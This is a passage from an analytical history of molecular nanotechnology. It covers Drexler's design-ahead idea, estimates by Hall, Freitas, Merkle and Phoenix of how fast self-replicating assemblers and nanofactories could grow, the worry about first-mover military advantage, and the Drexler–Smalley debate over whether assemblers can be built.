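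The order of events is also open to question. Drexler wrote that automated engineering and molecular technology would develop in parallel and help each other, and that assembler-built computers would provide the final burst of speed. AI systems that can do engineering work instead arrived on ordinary silicon chips, before anyone had built an assembler. This is consistent with the first step of his loop, but the second remains untried.

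### Design-ahead

Drexler thought engineers could use known science to design things that only future tools, such as assemblers, would be able to build. He called this design-ahead. People normally spend years after a new tool arrives working out what to make with it, but with assemblers, he expected designs to be ready from the start.

*Unbounding the Future* (1991), by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, distinguishes what natural law permits, what science already understands and what factories can now make. Practical engineers work on things that science understands and factories can make, while "exploratory engineers" work on things that science understands but no factory can make yet. In one of the book's scenarios, a student at the University of Michigan designs a molecular arm on a pocket computer. He twists a rod, sees from the colours that one bond is under too much stress,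 adds two atoms and tries again. Some of the arm's parts are still mock-ups, which he plans to fill in later.

Past inventors have designed things before they had the tools to build them. According to Foresight Institute, Leonardo da Vinci's ball bearings and chain drives and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer were workable in theory but needed parts more precise than anyone could then make. But in 1991 the Science Museum in London completed the calculating section of one of Babbage's engines from his 1840s drawings, keeping to a precision that Victorian workshops could have managed. It worked, so money and management may have held Babbage back as much as machining did. The builders also had to correct some mistakes in the drawings. Designing ahead can get a complicated machine nearly right, with some problems left to fix once the parts exist.

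Design-ahead is limited here because showing that a finished machine would work is much easier than showing how to build it with the tools available at the time. Even a thousand excellent designs for products made by assemblers would not bring the first assembler any closer. A design for the assembler itself would help, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that making one or more feasible designs widely available could significantly shorten its development.

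In 1991 computing power was another limit. *Unbounding the Future* acknowledged that no supercomputer of the time could model a machine of a million atoms and predicted that nanotechnology would provide computers that could, but ordinary chips made such models possible first.

Design-ahead would speed up progress temporarily, by creating a backlog of designs ready to build. Suppose an assembler becomes available in year 20 and each of a hundred products takes five years to design. Without design-ahead, the products appear in year 25 rather than year 20, when all hundred could otherwise appear. The public would see an astonishing jump, but once engineers had worked through the backlog, the pace would again depend on how fast they could produce new designs.

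### Would experiments slow it down?

If a machine can do an engineer's year of thinking in ten seconds, the remaining work, especially testing, becomes the slow part of engineering. Drexler anticipated this objection and conceded that experiments would cause delays, but he thought there would be fewer than one might expect.

The size of the problem is easy to underestimate. The next table compares the machine with a human team that takes a calendar year to do the same job, including tests, on the assumption that each engineer-year of design work needs a certain amount of experiment that cannot overlap with it.

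| Experiment per engineer-year of design | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 seconds | 3 million times |
| 1 minute | 70 seconds | 450,000 times |
| 1 hour | about 1 hour | 8,700 times |
| 1 day | about 1 day | 365 times |
| 30 days | about 30 days | 12 times |

If an experiment takes an hour, the machine spends 99.7 percent of its time waiting, and making it ten times faster would save almost no time. The pace of Drexler's leap therefore depends far more on how long the experiments take than on the million-fold increase in the speed of thought.

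Drexler argued that engineers have to test so much because ordinary materials are unpredictable. Nobody knows in advance how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, because that depends on tiny cracks, which depend on how the metal was made. An assembler would put every atom in its planned position, so designers could calculate more and test less. Tests would also be faster, because assemblers could build small apparatus in minutes, without anyone ordering parts and waiting for delivery, and could run a million experiments at once.

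Much of this is convincing for small machines. Ten million bends take nearly four months at one a second. A molecular device that makes a million movements a second would complete them in ten seconds. Wear, fatigue and rare failures would show up very quickly at that scale.

Running a million experiments at once helps only when the experiments are independent, as when a chemist wants to try a million variants of one molecule. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, twenty week-long rounds take twenty weeks, however many copies of the apparatus there are. There are also some tests that engineers can't speed up. A drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse, and a large structure has to stand in real weather.

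The more serious difficulty is that all the fast experiments need assemblers. Until the first assembler exists, researchers must test protein machines and crude molecular tools at the ordinary pace of a laboratory, using parts they cannot yet make exactly. Calculation is also less reliable at that stage, because a floppy protein in water is much harder to predict than a stiff block of diamond. Drexler's claim is therefore more plausible for the period after the breakthrough than for the years leading up to it. Even if he is right that mature nanotechnology would improve extremely fast, that is not a reason to expect it soon.

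### A leap that ends on a plateau

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler forecast that the leap would stop, though people often remember the book as a forecast of endless acceleration. He wrote that technology in many areas would quickly advance to the limits set by natural law, and that "advance will then halt on a lofty plateau of achievement."

The diamond fibre, for example, gets its strength from the bonds between carbon atoms, and better assemblers cannot make those bonds stronger. Once a factory can produce fibres with almost no flaws, there may be a few percent left to gain. The same applies to a computer whose signals already travel at close to the speed of light. The feedback gain *k* could therefore be far above 1 while products are full of flaws, then drop almost to zero within a generation or two.

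This makes his forecast easier to defend than one of unlimited improvement, because the loop only has to run for the few generations between protein machines and products near the physical limits. Ordinary materials are typically far weaker than their chemical bonds would allow, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

Drexler applied the same reasoning to copying. His replicators would run out of chemicals long before they outweighed the Earth. In chapter 10 he argued that even expansion into space could not sustain exponential growth. A civilisation that spreads outwards at a fixed speed fills a sphere, so the resources it can reach grow at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling will eventually outgrow them.

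The plateau applies to some fields more than others. Strength, speed and precision have physical limits that are fairly easy to state, but any limit on software, medicine or the design of very complicated systems is much harder to state, because the number of possible arrangements is practically endless. Drexler wisely limited his claim to "many areas".

### The first state to get there

In chapter 11 Drexler considered what such a leap would mean for states. In an ordinary arms race, a laboratory success takes years to become a weapon in the field, because someone has to design the weapon, test it and build the factories. Rivals use those years to catch up or find a defence. A state with both replicating assemblers and automated engineering could shorten every stage. Drexler concluded that the first state to make the breakthrough could build a decisive military force at unprecedented speed.

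*Unbounding the Future* turns this into a short scenario. Singapore is in a dispute with Japan and the United States. Instruments pick up odd readings in the South China Sea, then about a billion tons of unfamiliar automated weapons appear in coastal waters around the world. The Foresight Institute presents the book's scenarios as tools for thinking and warns that they cannot show what will happen.

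On Drexler's figures, one replicator that doubled every 1,000 seconds would grow to a billion tons in a little over a day, but supplies would become a problem long before then. If the weapons were mostly carbon taken from carbon dioxide, splitting the molecules alone would take at least 3 × 10¹⁹ joules, more than a month of the world's energy use in 1991. A small country would struggle to find that much energy quickly, let alone secretly. It could start from oil or coal instead, but other people would notice the shipments.

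The case for a decisive lead depends on how large an advantage a small head start gives. If two rivals double their number of machines every 1,000 seconds, a ten-hour lead gives the leader 68.7 billion times as many machines. If each doubling takes 39 days, as it would at a ribosome's pace, the same ten hours give an advantage of less than one percent. The advantage also shrinks once the leader runs short of energy or materials, since the follower can keep growing after the leader has stopped.

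A leader can also lose its head start when others imitate it. In a longer scenario in Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, the thirteenth chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, a Japanese project builds the first assembler. After the demonstration, even short-sighted funding agencies pay for projects of their own. A French laboratory soon succeeds with an assembler that works on somewhat different principles, and the United States follows a year later. Each group keeps some details of its methods secret, but this hardly slows the spread of the basic technology, and public life goes on much as before.

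The two scenarios are compatible only because they describe different moments. In the longer one, the first assembler works in the laboratory, but years of work remain. In the Singapore story, somebody has finished that work in secret. Drexler's inference in chapter 11 requires the second situation, in which one country has mature replicators, working weapon designs and automated engineering while its rivals have none of them. Design-ahead makes that a little less likely, since a rival can also prepare designs and use them as soon as its own assemblers run. A much later essay, *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA*, also says that a long period of development with clear warning signs is likely, which would give other states time to react.

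### How soon, and how sudden

*Unbounding the Future* is more careful than *Engines of Creation* about how long the leap would take. It still says that progress would speed up "because better molecular machines can help build even better molecular machines." But it predicts that the development would take years or decades, which is gradual by the standards of daily life and sudden only against the whole of human history. It also says that it would be rash to assume the consequences were many years away.

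They also said the pace would depend on people's decisions. Researchers choose projects partly based on what their tools allow, funders choose among the proposals, and politicians respond to what they think the public wants. Foresight Institute concludes from this that decisions about developing tools will set the pace of nanotechnology. A development loop that needs grant approval at each step is much slower than one that needs only assemblers and computers.

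Stewart Brand, the American writer who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, put it more boldly in the foreword, writing that nanotechnology breakthroughs were "likely to be self-accelerating and self-proliferating", as advances in information technology had been for decades. The comparison supports only "self-accelerating", because computers had helped engineers design better computers but had never made copies of themselves. *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) likened *Engines of Creation* to a manifesto and called the movement around it a cult.

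Drexler was reluctant to give dates. The clearest he offered in the first ten years came in 1994, according to Foresight Institute's *Changing the world with a nanofabricator that could make anything*, when he advised people counting on the benefits of nanotechnology to plan on waiting 20 years, and people worried that a competitor would get it first to plan on 10. Both numbers are cautious, one late and the other early, and neither is a prediction of when assemblers would arrive, but they suggest that he thought a date between 2004 and 2014 quite possible. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle wrote that one to two decades of further development was plausible, and that most estimates ran from one to four. More than 23 years after Drexler gave his advice, Foresight Institute found several promising routes towards early and very limited prototypes, but no sign that anyone was close to the real thing.

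## 1991 to 2004: calculating how fast the generations could run

Drexler's advice about planning on 10 or 20 years concerned the wait for the first assembler. The pace after that is easier to calculate, if one assumes that the assembler works. Between 1991 and 2004, several engineers estimated how long it would take to get from a microscopic machine to useful amounts of output. Their estimates range from 34 thousandths of a second to 69 days.

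### A kilogram in an hour

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book developed from his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), contained the first detailed factory design. The factory would weigh about a kilogram and take in small organic molecules dissolved in a liquid. In about an hour it would make an object of about a kilogram, some 20 centimetres across, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. If it could make all its own components, it could also make a second factory in about an hour. Drexler's headline claims, reproduced by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, were a little more cautious, allowing up to 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) to make the one-kilogram object and the same for a production system to double itself.

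The molecules would pass through a sorting mechanism into mills, which are molecular assembly lines. A belt carries molecules past a row of stations, each of which repeats a single reaction. The mills would make blocks about a micrometre across. Programmable arms would then join the blocks into larger and larger pieces, with bigger and slower machines at each of ten stages. Drexler gave the example of a car that robots assemble from a thousand pieces, after smaller robots have assembled each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on. Ten levels would be enough to get from molecules to a car, because a thousand to the tenth power is 10³⁰, and a car has fewer atoms than that.

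Building a kilogram of diamond in an hour is less implausible than it sounds. The diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if each arm places a million atoms a second, the job needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms. At 10 million atoms apiece, these would weigh only 3 grams in total. That leaves nearly all of the factory's weight for slower machinery, and most of the hour for moving large blocks and carrying off heat. The most doubtful assumption is that each arm can place a million atoms a second.

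A review by the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, according to Open Philanthropy, but concluded that the speeds and error rates of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) was more favorable, finding that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, though perhaps not at the full speeds in the book. It also found that researchers had published only a handful of relevant experiments.

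### From the factory back to the laboratory

Nobody could build such a factory in 1992, so Drexler ended the book with ways to reach it. He used a planning method called backward chaining, in which a planner starts from the goal, looks for a simpler system that could build it, then a simpler one that could build that, and continues until reaching something a laboratory can make now. Scientists more often work forwards, choosing each next step because it looks interesting and fundable. Drexler thought working forwards would not work for molecular manufacturing, which he said "cannot be achieved in a few steps or a few years," in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints.

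Read from the laboratory upwards, the chain has four stages:

1. Researchers make the first building blocks, either medium-sized ones that drift together in a liquid or small ones that they put in place mechanically.
2. The first molecular machines work in a liquid and build with materials softer than diamond.
3. Better machines, with a sealed and chemically inert interior, build with diamond-like materials.
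4. Microscopic systems of that kind build a factory for large products.

This is a plan for improvement, since each stage can do things the previous one cannot. Accuracy is one example. Drexler's smallest diamond-building assembler would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and it could tolerate one error in 100 million operations, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. If each operation places one atom, about 82 percent of its copies would be perfect. Mature systems would make one error in 10¹⁵ operations, so only one copy in 50 million would contain an error.

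Merkle compared the intermediate systems to base camps on a mountain. He offered one of his own designs as a last camp, close enough to the goal that the remaining steps looked clear. The earlier systems have been much harder to specify. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that Freitas and Merkle founded, says the first comprehensive description of an experimental route to a nanofactory came in 2025.

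### Hall's formula

In 1999 Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, reduced the question of speed to a short formula. A machine's generation time, *g*, is its size divided by its speed:

*g* = *s* / (*a* × *n*)

Here *s* is the number of assembly steps it takes to build the machine, *n* is the number of working units it has, such as robot arms, and *a* is the number of steps each unit performs per second.

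Suppose an engineer gives the machine a second arm, which doubles its size. It now works twice as fast, but each copy takes twice as many steps, so *g* stays the same. Hall concluded that adding more of the same is useless in a replicator.

The conclusion depends on the whole machine doubling. Drexler's 1986 replicator had a billion atoms, by his cautious estimate, and each arm had only about a million of them. Going from one arm to ten would enlarge that machine by less than 1 percent and make copying almost ten times faster. Beyond about a thousand arms, the arms would outweigh everything else, and adding more could at most double the speed.

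In Hall's analysis, specialisation speeds up copying because a unit that does only one job can be both simpler and faster than a general-purpose arm. In an invented example, a machine that takes 100 steps to build and performs one step a second copies itself in 100 seconds. Adding a specialised unit that takes 10 steps to build and performs five a second raises the total to 110 steps and the speed to six steps a second. If the machine can keep both units busy, it copies itself in about 18 seconds.

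Hall then compared two machines at opposite extremes. The simple one is a single robot arm with a receiver for instructions that people broadcast from outside. Drexler's arm had 4 million atoms without motors or a tool, so Hall assumed 10 million for the complete machine. He also assumed that the arm's motors would need an average of 10,000 small steps to place each atom, including the time to change tools. A copy therefore takes

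10,000,000 × 10,000 = 10¹¹ steps

and at a million steps a second this is 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Hall set the threshold for useful output at 10²⁰ atoms a second, which is about 7 grams of diamond an hour. One arm places 100 atoms a second, so reaching the threshold takes 10¹⁸ arms. Growing from one arm to that many takes 60 doublings, or about 69 days at about 28 hours each. The whole population would weigh roughly 200 grams.

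Drexler's 1986 replicator had a hundred times as many atoms as Hall's but was supposed to copy itself in 1,000 seconds, a hundredth of the time. Almost all of the difference comes from the 10,000 motor steps per atom that Hall counted and Drexler left out.

Hall's complex machine consists of about 100 mills, for gears, bearings, motors, pipes and other parts. He spaced the stations 10 nanometres apart and ran the belts at 10 metres a second, so that each mill would finish a part every billionth of a second. The machine has 2 × 10¹² atoms, 200,000 times as many as the simple one, but it places 10¹⁵ atoms a second and copies itself in 2 milliseconds. After 17 doublings, or 34 milliseconds, it reaches the threshold that the arms take 69 days to reach.

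### When to stop copying

Someone with one arm and the plans for the mill system has to decide what the arm should do first. If it starts on the mill system at once, the work will take more than 600 years. If it copies itself first, many arms can share the work, but the copying also takes time. Hall's formula for the total is

*T* = *g* × (*d* + *S* / (*s* × 2*ᵈ*))

where *d* is the number of doublings before the arms switch to construction and *S* is the size of the job. The total is smallest when the combined size of the arms reaches 69 percent of the size of the job.

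One more doubling takes one generation and halves the remaining construction time, so it saves time only if construction would otherwise take more than two generations. With Hall's numbers, further doubling stops saving time after 17 doublings.

| Doublings first | Time copying | Time building the mill system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 634 years | 634 years |
| 10 | 12 days | 226 days | 238 days |
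| 15 | 17.4 days | 7.1 days | 24.4 days |
| 17 | 19.7 days | 1.8 days | 21.4 days |
| 20 | 23.1 days | 0.2 days | 23.4 days |
| 30 | 34.7 days | 19 seconds | 34.7 days |

Stopping the copying much too early can waste centuries, compared with a few days for continuing too long. The best plan takes three weeks, after which the mill system needs only 34 milliseconds. The arms would need 69 days by themselves, more than three times as long, and all of the saving comes from having a better design to switch to.

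Hall then considered a longer series of designs, each 5.8 times the size of the one before and able to copy itself in half the time. The best policy is to double each design twice and have the four machines build one machine of the next design. This takes about 100 hours for the first design, 50 for the next and 25 for the one after that. Because the times keep halving, even an endless series would finish within about 200 hours, or a little over eight days. Hall wrote "a week and a half", which is longer than his figures imply. He suggested the name "Zeno's Factory", after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about endlessly divided journeys.

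This is the most literal version of the four-step argument, in which each generation builds a better one in less time. Under Hall's assumptions, a single machine of the 18th design would reach useful capacity.

| Route from one arm to useful capacity | Designs needed | Construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the arm throughout | 1 | 69 days |
| Copy the arm 17 times, then build the mill system | 2 | 21 days |
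| Build a series of ever larger and faster machines | 18 | 8 days |

The series saves 61 days compared with plain copying, but it needs 17 more designs. If engineers produced these one after another and took more than about three and a half days on each, continuing to copy the first arm would be quicker. Hall saw that all the designs would have to be ready almost at once, and concluded that the real limit on construction is design time.

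Hall also assumed that each design would be twice as fast to copy as the last. The machines only build from the plans they receive, so his model shows how quickly successively better machines could be built if somebody had already worked out all the improvements.

### How fast is an arm?

Freitas and Merkle reworked Hall's comparison in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, their survey of replicating machines of all kinds. They slowed the mill belts from 10 metres a second to 5 millimetres a second, the speed in *Nanosystems*. But they assumed arms that needed only two movements per atom, at a microsecond each, making them 5,000 times faster than Hall's.

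| Assumptions | Time for arms to copy themselves | Time for mills to copy themselves | Advantage of mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 28 hours | 2 milliseconds | 50 million times |
| Freitas and Merkle | 40 seconds | 1 second | 40 times |
| Other figures from *Nanosystems* | about 5 seconds | about 3 seconds | less than 2 times |

Nobody had built an arm or a mill of this kind, so nobody could measure which row was right. The choice matters a great deal, because if an arm can copy itself in 40 seconds, plain copying reaches useful capacity in about half an hour, and Hall's switching between designs would save only minutes.

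Freitas and Merkle point out that a system made of mills also loses nearly all of its ability to vary what it makes. An arm can start on a different product as soon as it gets new instructions. A machine made of mills would be very good at copying itself but poor at building a better successor, because new kinds of part would require new mills. Car makers faced a similar choice and moved from single-purpose assembly lines to flexible ones that use robots.

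The survey also covers a simple way to speed up copying, which is to put each new component to work as soon as it is ready instead of waiting for the whole copy. The machinery then grows like continuously compounded interest. In the limit, it grows by a factor of 2.718 per generation instead of 2, which gives 463 times as much machinery after 20 generations as doubling would.

An example in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) has a different pattern of acceleration. Freitas imagined a team of 100 laboratory microscopes, each placing one atom a second, that spends a million seconds (nearly 12 days) building a first assembler of 100 million atoms. The assembler, whose arms are about a million times smaller, then copies itself in 100 seconds. After 48 doublings, which take 80 minutes, there are about 300 trillion assemblers. The speed increases only in the step from large instruments to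 small machines, and each of the 48 generations after it takes the same time. Freitas noted that he had ignored many complications, such as how slowly parts drift through a liquid to reach the machines.

### Phoenix's nanofactory

Chris Phoenix, who was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, wanted to know how long it would take to get from one working assembler to a factory that fits on a table. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) assumed that the assembler, which he called a fabricator, already existed. He avoided mills because each station in a mill performs only one operation, and nobody had worked out how many stations were needed to make every part of a factory. This is a fair criticism of Drexler's factory, whose one-hour copying time depends on it making all its own parts.

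In Phoenix's design, each fabricator builds a block of its own size, a cube 200 nanometres wide. Other machinery joins eight blocks into a cube twice as wide, then eight of those into a larger one, and so on. After 19 steps, the cube is 10.5 centimetres wide and weighs up to 4 kilograms. The factory is about a metre across but mostly empty, and weighs about 9 kilograms.

One production cycle takes three hours, a figure that Phoenix called "plausible, though not defensible". It comes from Merkle's calculation that his assembler design would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms because its instructions arrived as pressure pulses through a liquid. Without that restriction, it could run about ten times faster. A factory that makes 4 kilograms per cycle needs two or three cycles to make its own mass, plus one to replace blocks that background radiation has spoiled. So it can duplicate itself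 in three or four cycles, or 9 to 12 hours.

The bootstrapping starts with a single fabricator. An operator would attach carbon nanotubes to it as wires and hollow glass needles as pipes. Each device then builds one with twice its capacity, in three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Cycles per step | Total cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fabricator to 4,096 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| First module with its own computer and spare fabricators | 1 | 3 | 3 |
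| One module to the full factory | 44 | 5 or more | 220 or more |

Phoenix put the total at 250 to 300 cycles. At three hours each, they would take 31 to 38 days, which he rounded up to about 40.

A doubling takes 6 hours at the start of this process and at least 15 at the end. The generations get slower because a larger factory needs walls, computers and lifting gear, which do no chemistry. It also needs spares, since some of its roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ fabricators will always be broken. Phoenix's design includes nine units wherever eight would do, at four successive levels, which adds about 60 percent to the number of fabricators. The fabricator itself hardly changes from the first device to the last. The process adds size, reliability and the ability to make large objects, which are all valuable, but it does not make the next step come sooner.

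The 40-day estimate also depends on each of about 60 devices working the first time. A week of debugging for each would stretch the process to well over a year. Phoenix expected much less debugging, because most of the devices are larger versions of the ones before and engineers could test them in simulation while the fabricator was still under development. He was replying to Kaehler (1996), who argued that the need to test every new product would prevent any sudden jump in capability. Phoenix gives good reasons to think the interval between fabricator and factory could be short, but as he acknowledged, his paper does not deal with the difficulty of making the fabricator, which chemists were by then disputing.

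Limited energy would end the doubling fairly soon. Phoenix allowed 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product, so a working factory would give off about 200 kilowatts of heat. A one-gigawatt power station could run about 5,000 of them, and factories that doubled in number every 12 hours would reach that total in less than a week. From then on, growth would depend on the supply of electricity. Phoenix calculated that one such station, with cooling included, could support a constant output of about 12,000 new factories a day.

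The same energy figure also applies to Zeno's Factory. The 25th machine in Hall's series would weigh about 400 grams and copy itself in 6 milliseconds, which would take about 35 gigawatts. Each design uses nearly 12 times as much power as the one before, so making the machinery a hundred times more efficient would allow only about two more designs. Hall expected limits on the supply of materials, energy and instructions to stop the series soon after this point.

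### Robot arms that build robot arms

Putting finished parts together is much easier than making the parts. As proof, Freitas pointed to wooden-block replicators from the late 1950s. When a joined pair of specially shaped blocks was shaken in a tray with loose ones, it made the loose blocks link up into more pairs until no loose blocks were left. Hall reached a similar conclusion from his own analysis. He wrote that if some other technology can supply usable parts, the first thing to build from them is a machine that assembles parts rather than one that makes them.

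The Texas company Zyvex, which James von Ehr had founded to build an assembler, designed a system like this in 2000. Its robot arms would be tens or hundreds of micrometres in size, far larger than molecules. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes one arm on a silicon wafer picking up flat parts and assembling a second arm on a facing wafer. The two arms build two more, the four build another four, and so on. Zyvex called this exponential assembly.

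To keep the arms simple, Zyvex gave each one only two rotating joints and a gripper. The wafers would move in three directions, carrying their arms with them. Every arm on a wafer would make the same movement at the same time, so each part had to be in exactly the right place beforehand. The parts would be made by lithography, the process used to make chips. If each square millimetre had room for 25 arms, a figure assumed here for illustration, two facing wafers 20 centimetres across would be full after the number of arms had doubled about 21 times.

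Zyvex received a patent on the method in 2003. In 2001 it had won a five-year, $25 million contract from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop miniature assemblers and then shrink them towards the nanometre scale. The arms would not have produced that improvement themselves, because an arm that can only assemble parts with micrometre-sized features cannot make finer ones. Engineers would have had to redesign the parts and find another way to make them.

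| System | What gets copied | What improves | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's factory | The whole factory | Nothing, once it is running; materials and accuracy improve in the stages leading up to it | Raw molecules, energy, instructions |
| Hall's series | Each design, twice | Size and speed, with every new design | The first arm, all the designs, materials, energy |
| Phoenix's nanofactory | Fabricators, then modules, then factories | Scale and reliability | The first fabricator, designs, raw molecules, power, cooling |
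| Zyvex's arms | The arm | Nothing | Finished parts, power, control signals, movement of the wafers |

The factor in the last column affects how far each kind of growth can go. Zyvex's arms could keep doubling in number only while a chip plant made parts for them, and chip plants cannot build themselves. A passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* says this is why each generation of chip production lines is more expensive than the last. It says a nanotechnology plant should avoid the problem because the plant contains the same technology it uses to make its products.

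### Exponential manufacturing without free-living replicators

The same passage favors the term "exponential assembly" over "self-replication" because people are less likely to confuse it with life. By 2004 that confusion had become a serious nuisance to the field. People feared gray goo from every proposal in which machines made machines, including ones that could never have worked outside a laboratory.

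Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe exponential manufacturing* in the journal *Nanotechnology* in June 2004, and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, announced it in *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004). They argued that manufacturing does not need the small self-replicating machines that early proposals, including Drexler's own, had concentrated on. For capacity to grow exponentially, a factory only has to be able to make the equipment for more factories. It doesn't have to move around, find its own raw materials or work without an operator. A nanofactory could sit on a table, use purified chemicals that do not occur in nature, and stop when someone turned off the supply.

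The argument is convincing about what manufacturing requires, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of doubling. Hall called a system self-replicating if something inside it makes every kind of machine it contains, even when the materials, power and control come from outside. A nanofactory that makes nanofactories meets that definition. If its owners keep buying chemicals and electricity, the number of factories can double every 12 hours, as a population of free-living replicators could, but people can stop the factories from multiplying.

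Phoenix and Drexler did not say that a free-living replicator was impossible, and both later told Open Philanthropy that the laws of physics would allow one. Drexler added that one could come about only through deliberate design. Both considered other dangers, such as new weapons, more urgent.

Recursive improvement works just as well with this change, and Hall had even found that independence hinders it. In the fastest schedules, a machine copies itself only a few times before it moves on to something else, so the equipment it would need to operate alone is mostly wasted weight. He proposed keeping all the machines attached to a shared framework that supplies them with parts and instructions. His system would start with a small piece of framework, one assembly robot and a pile of parts. In its mature form, assembly lines would build robots and the robots would build more assembly lines,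 so no machine would copy itself.

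## 2000 to 2008: the dispute over whether the first assembler can be built

Phoenix's figure of 40 days and Hall's of eight days both assume a working first machine, which nobody had built. If the first generation is never built, even a large feedback gain *k* has nothing to multiply.

The American chemist Richard Smalley thought the first assembler could never be built. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules, and he was a leading advocate of public spending on nanotechnology. If he was right, the speed calculations of the 1990s described a process that could not begin. A weaker version of his claim would weaken the argument nearly as much, because an assembler that could carry out only a few chemical reactions might work well and still be unable to build its successor.

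### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made his case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (*Scientific American*, September 2001), which Finney (2001) quoted at length on a mailing list. Every chemical bond depends on the exact positions of the atoms around it, so a robot arm that inserts one atom must also control the neighbouring ones. Smalley supposed that this would take a separate arm for each atom. The arms would have "fat fingers", because they are also made of atoms, and too few of them would fit around a reaction site about a nanometre across. They would also have "sticky fingers", because the atom would bond to the hand carrying it, and the hand often could not release it in the right place. He called both problems fundamental and answered "never" to the question of how soon such robots would appear.

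Four years earlier, in an interview with Pescovitz, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, he had said that some 10 or 20 atoms near the site of a reaction play a critical part in it, and that each can move in three directions. With 20 atoms, that makes 60 quantities to control. A rigid tool lets its operator control only six, three for position and three for angle, and the dispute is about the other 54.

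Drexler and his allies expected that a machine would not need to control every atom in a reaction, because the atoms in a molecule are already held close to their places by bonds to their neighbours. Similarly, someone closing a drawer only has to push it, because the runners keep it straight. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that many reactions involve only two molecules. One can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other, as Ho and Lee had already done with a scanning tunnelling microscope. Chemists could also make parts of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary methods for the machine to join, which would give the gripper much more room.

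A diagram by Drexler shows one way a tool could release the fragment it carries, despite the sticky fingers problem. The tool pushes a small, very reactive carbon fragment into a strained double bond on the workpiece. It then twists by 90 degrees to break half of the double bond that still ties the fragment to the tool, and pulls to break the other half. Drexler was proposing this sequence, not reporting an experiment, but it addresses the objection directly because it makes the release a step in the design.

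Both objections fail as proofs of impossibility. The ribosome builds exact molecules without a finger for every atom, and it lets go of them. Freitas and Merkle also point out that a proof of impossibility has to rule out every design, while one working design would show that assemblers are possible. Smalley had been less absolute in 1997, when he told Pescovitz that the robot's finger would need a catalyst or enzyme at the end, "and then I think you can do it."

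In the same interview he raised a problem that received much less attention. The promise of abundance depended on an assembler fitting into a cubic micrometre, so that a coffee cup could hold billions. He asked what would happen if it needed a cubic centimetre. A cubic centimetre of diamond contains about 1.8 × 10²³ atoms, and a single arm placing a million atoms a second would need more than five billion years to copy it. Even if the chemistry works, the series can therefore fail if the machine needs too much equipment around each working tip.

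### Four letters about enzymes and water

In 2003 Drexler published an open letter to Smalley. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it that December with three more letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters as a debate about whether assemblers are physically possible.

Drexler complained that Smalley had criticized a machine nobody had proposed. He said assemblers would position reactive molecules, not loose atoms, and "like enzymes and ribosomes" would not need the fingers Smalley described.

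Smalley apologised for any offence and said that *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology. He agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the machine would get its enzymes, how it would pick the right one, and how it would notice a damaged one. Enzymes work in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water. No living thing makes silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. Smalley concluded that a wet assembler could make little beyond the materials of biology, while a dry one would require a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

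Drexler rejected both options. His factories would use computers, conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes or cells, with spare parts to cover failures. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes, some by depositing hot gas on a surface. Mechanical positioning would add control over where each reaction happens. It would hold two molecules in the best alignment while their vibrations brought them together more than a trillion times a second, and keep apart molecules that might react wrongly. He expected about a million reliable steps a second for well-chosen molecules.

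Drexler had the stronger argument about water. Smalley and his colleagues had discovered fullerenes by vaporising graphite into helium, without water. Chemists had also shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents. Drexler wrote in a June 2004 letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. Merkle counted eight readers' letters in the magazine that January, with five in favour of molecular manufacturing, one against and two sceptical, according to Foresight Institute's *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*. But a letters page is a poor sample of chemists' opinion, and Merkle was on Drexler's side.

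Drexler's examples of dry chemistry prove less than he needed. A furnace that deposits diamond grows it in bulk, where a few misplaced atoms do no harm, but a machine that must put every atom of a gear in its planned position can't rely on the same process.

### Can position alone steer a reaction?

Smalley's last letter contains his best objection, which doesn't depend on his arguments about fingers or water. He accepted that a robot arm could make two molecules react by pushing them together, but said that it would usually produce the wrong reaction. Two molecules can rearrange their atoms in many ways, each like a different pass through a mountain range. Pushing supplies the energy to get over some pass, but not necessarily the right one. An enzyme surrounds the molecules with a large, carefully shaped group of atoms that makes one pass much easier than the others. Smalley thought a robot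 arm would need a similar tool.

Drexler replied in a letter that an engineer who gets the wrong product can change the angle, the molecules or the groups of atoms next to them, or choose another target. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of workable reactions and targets would be anything but "a very, very short list."

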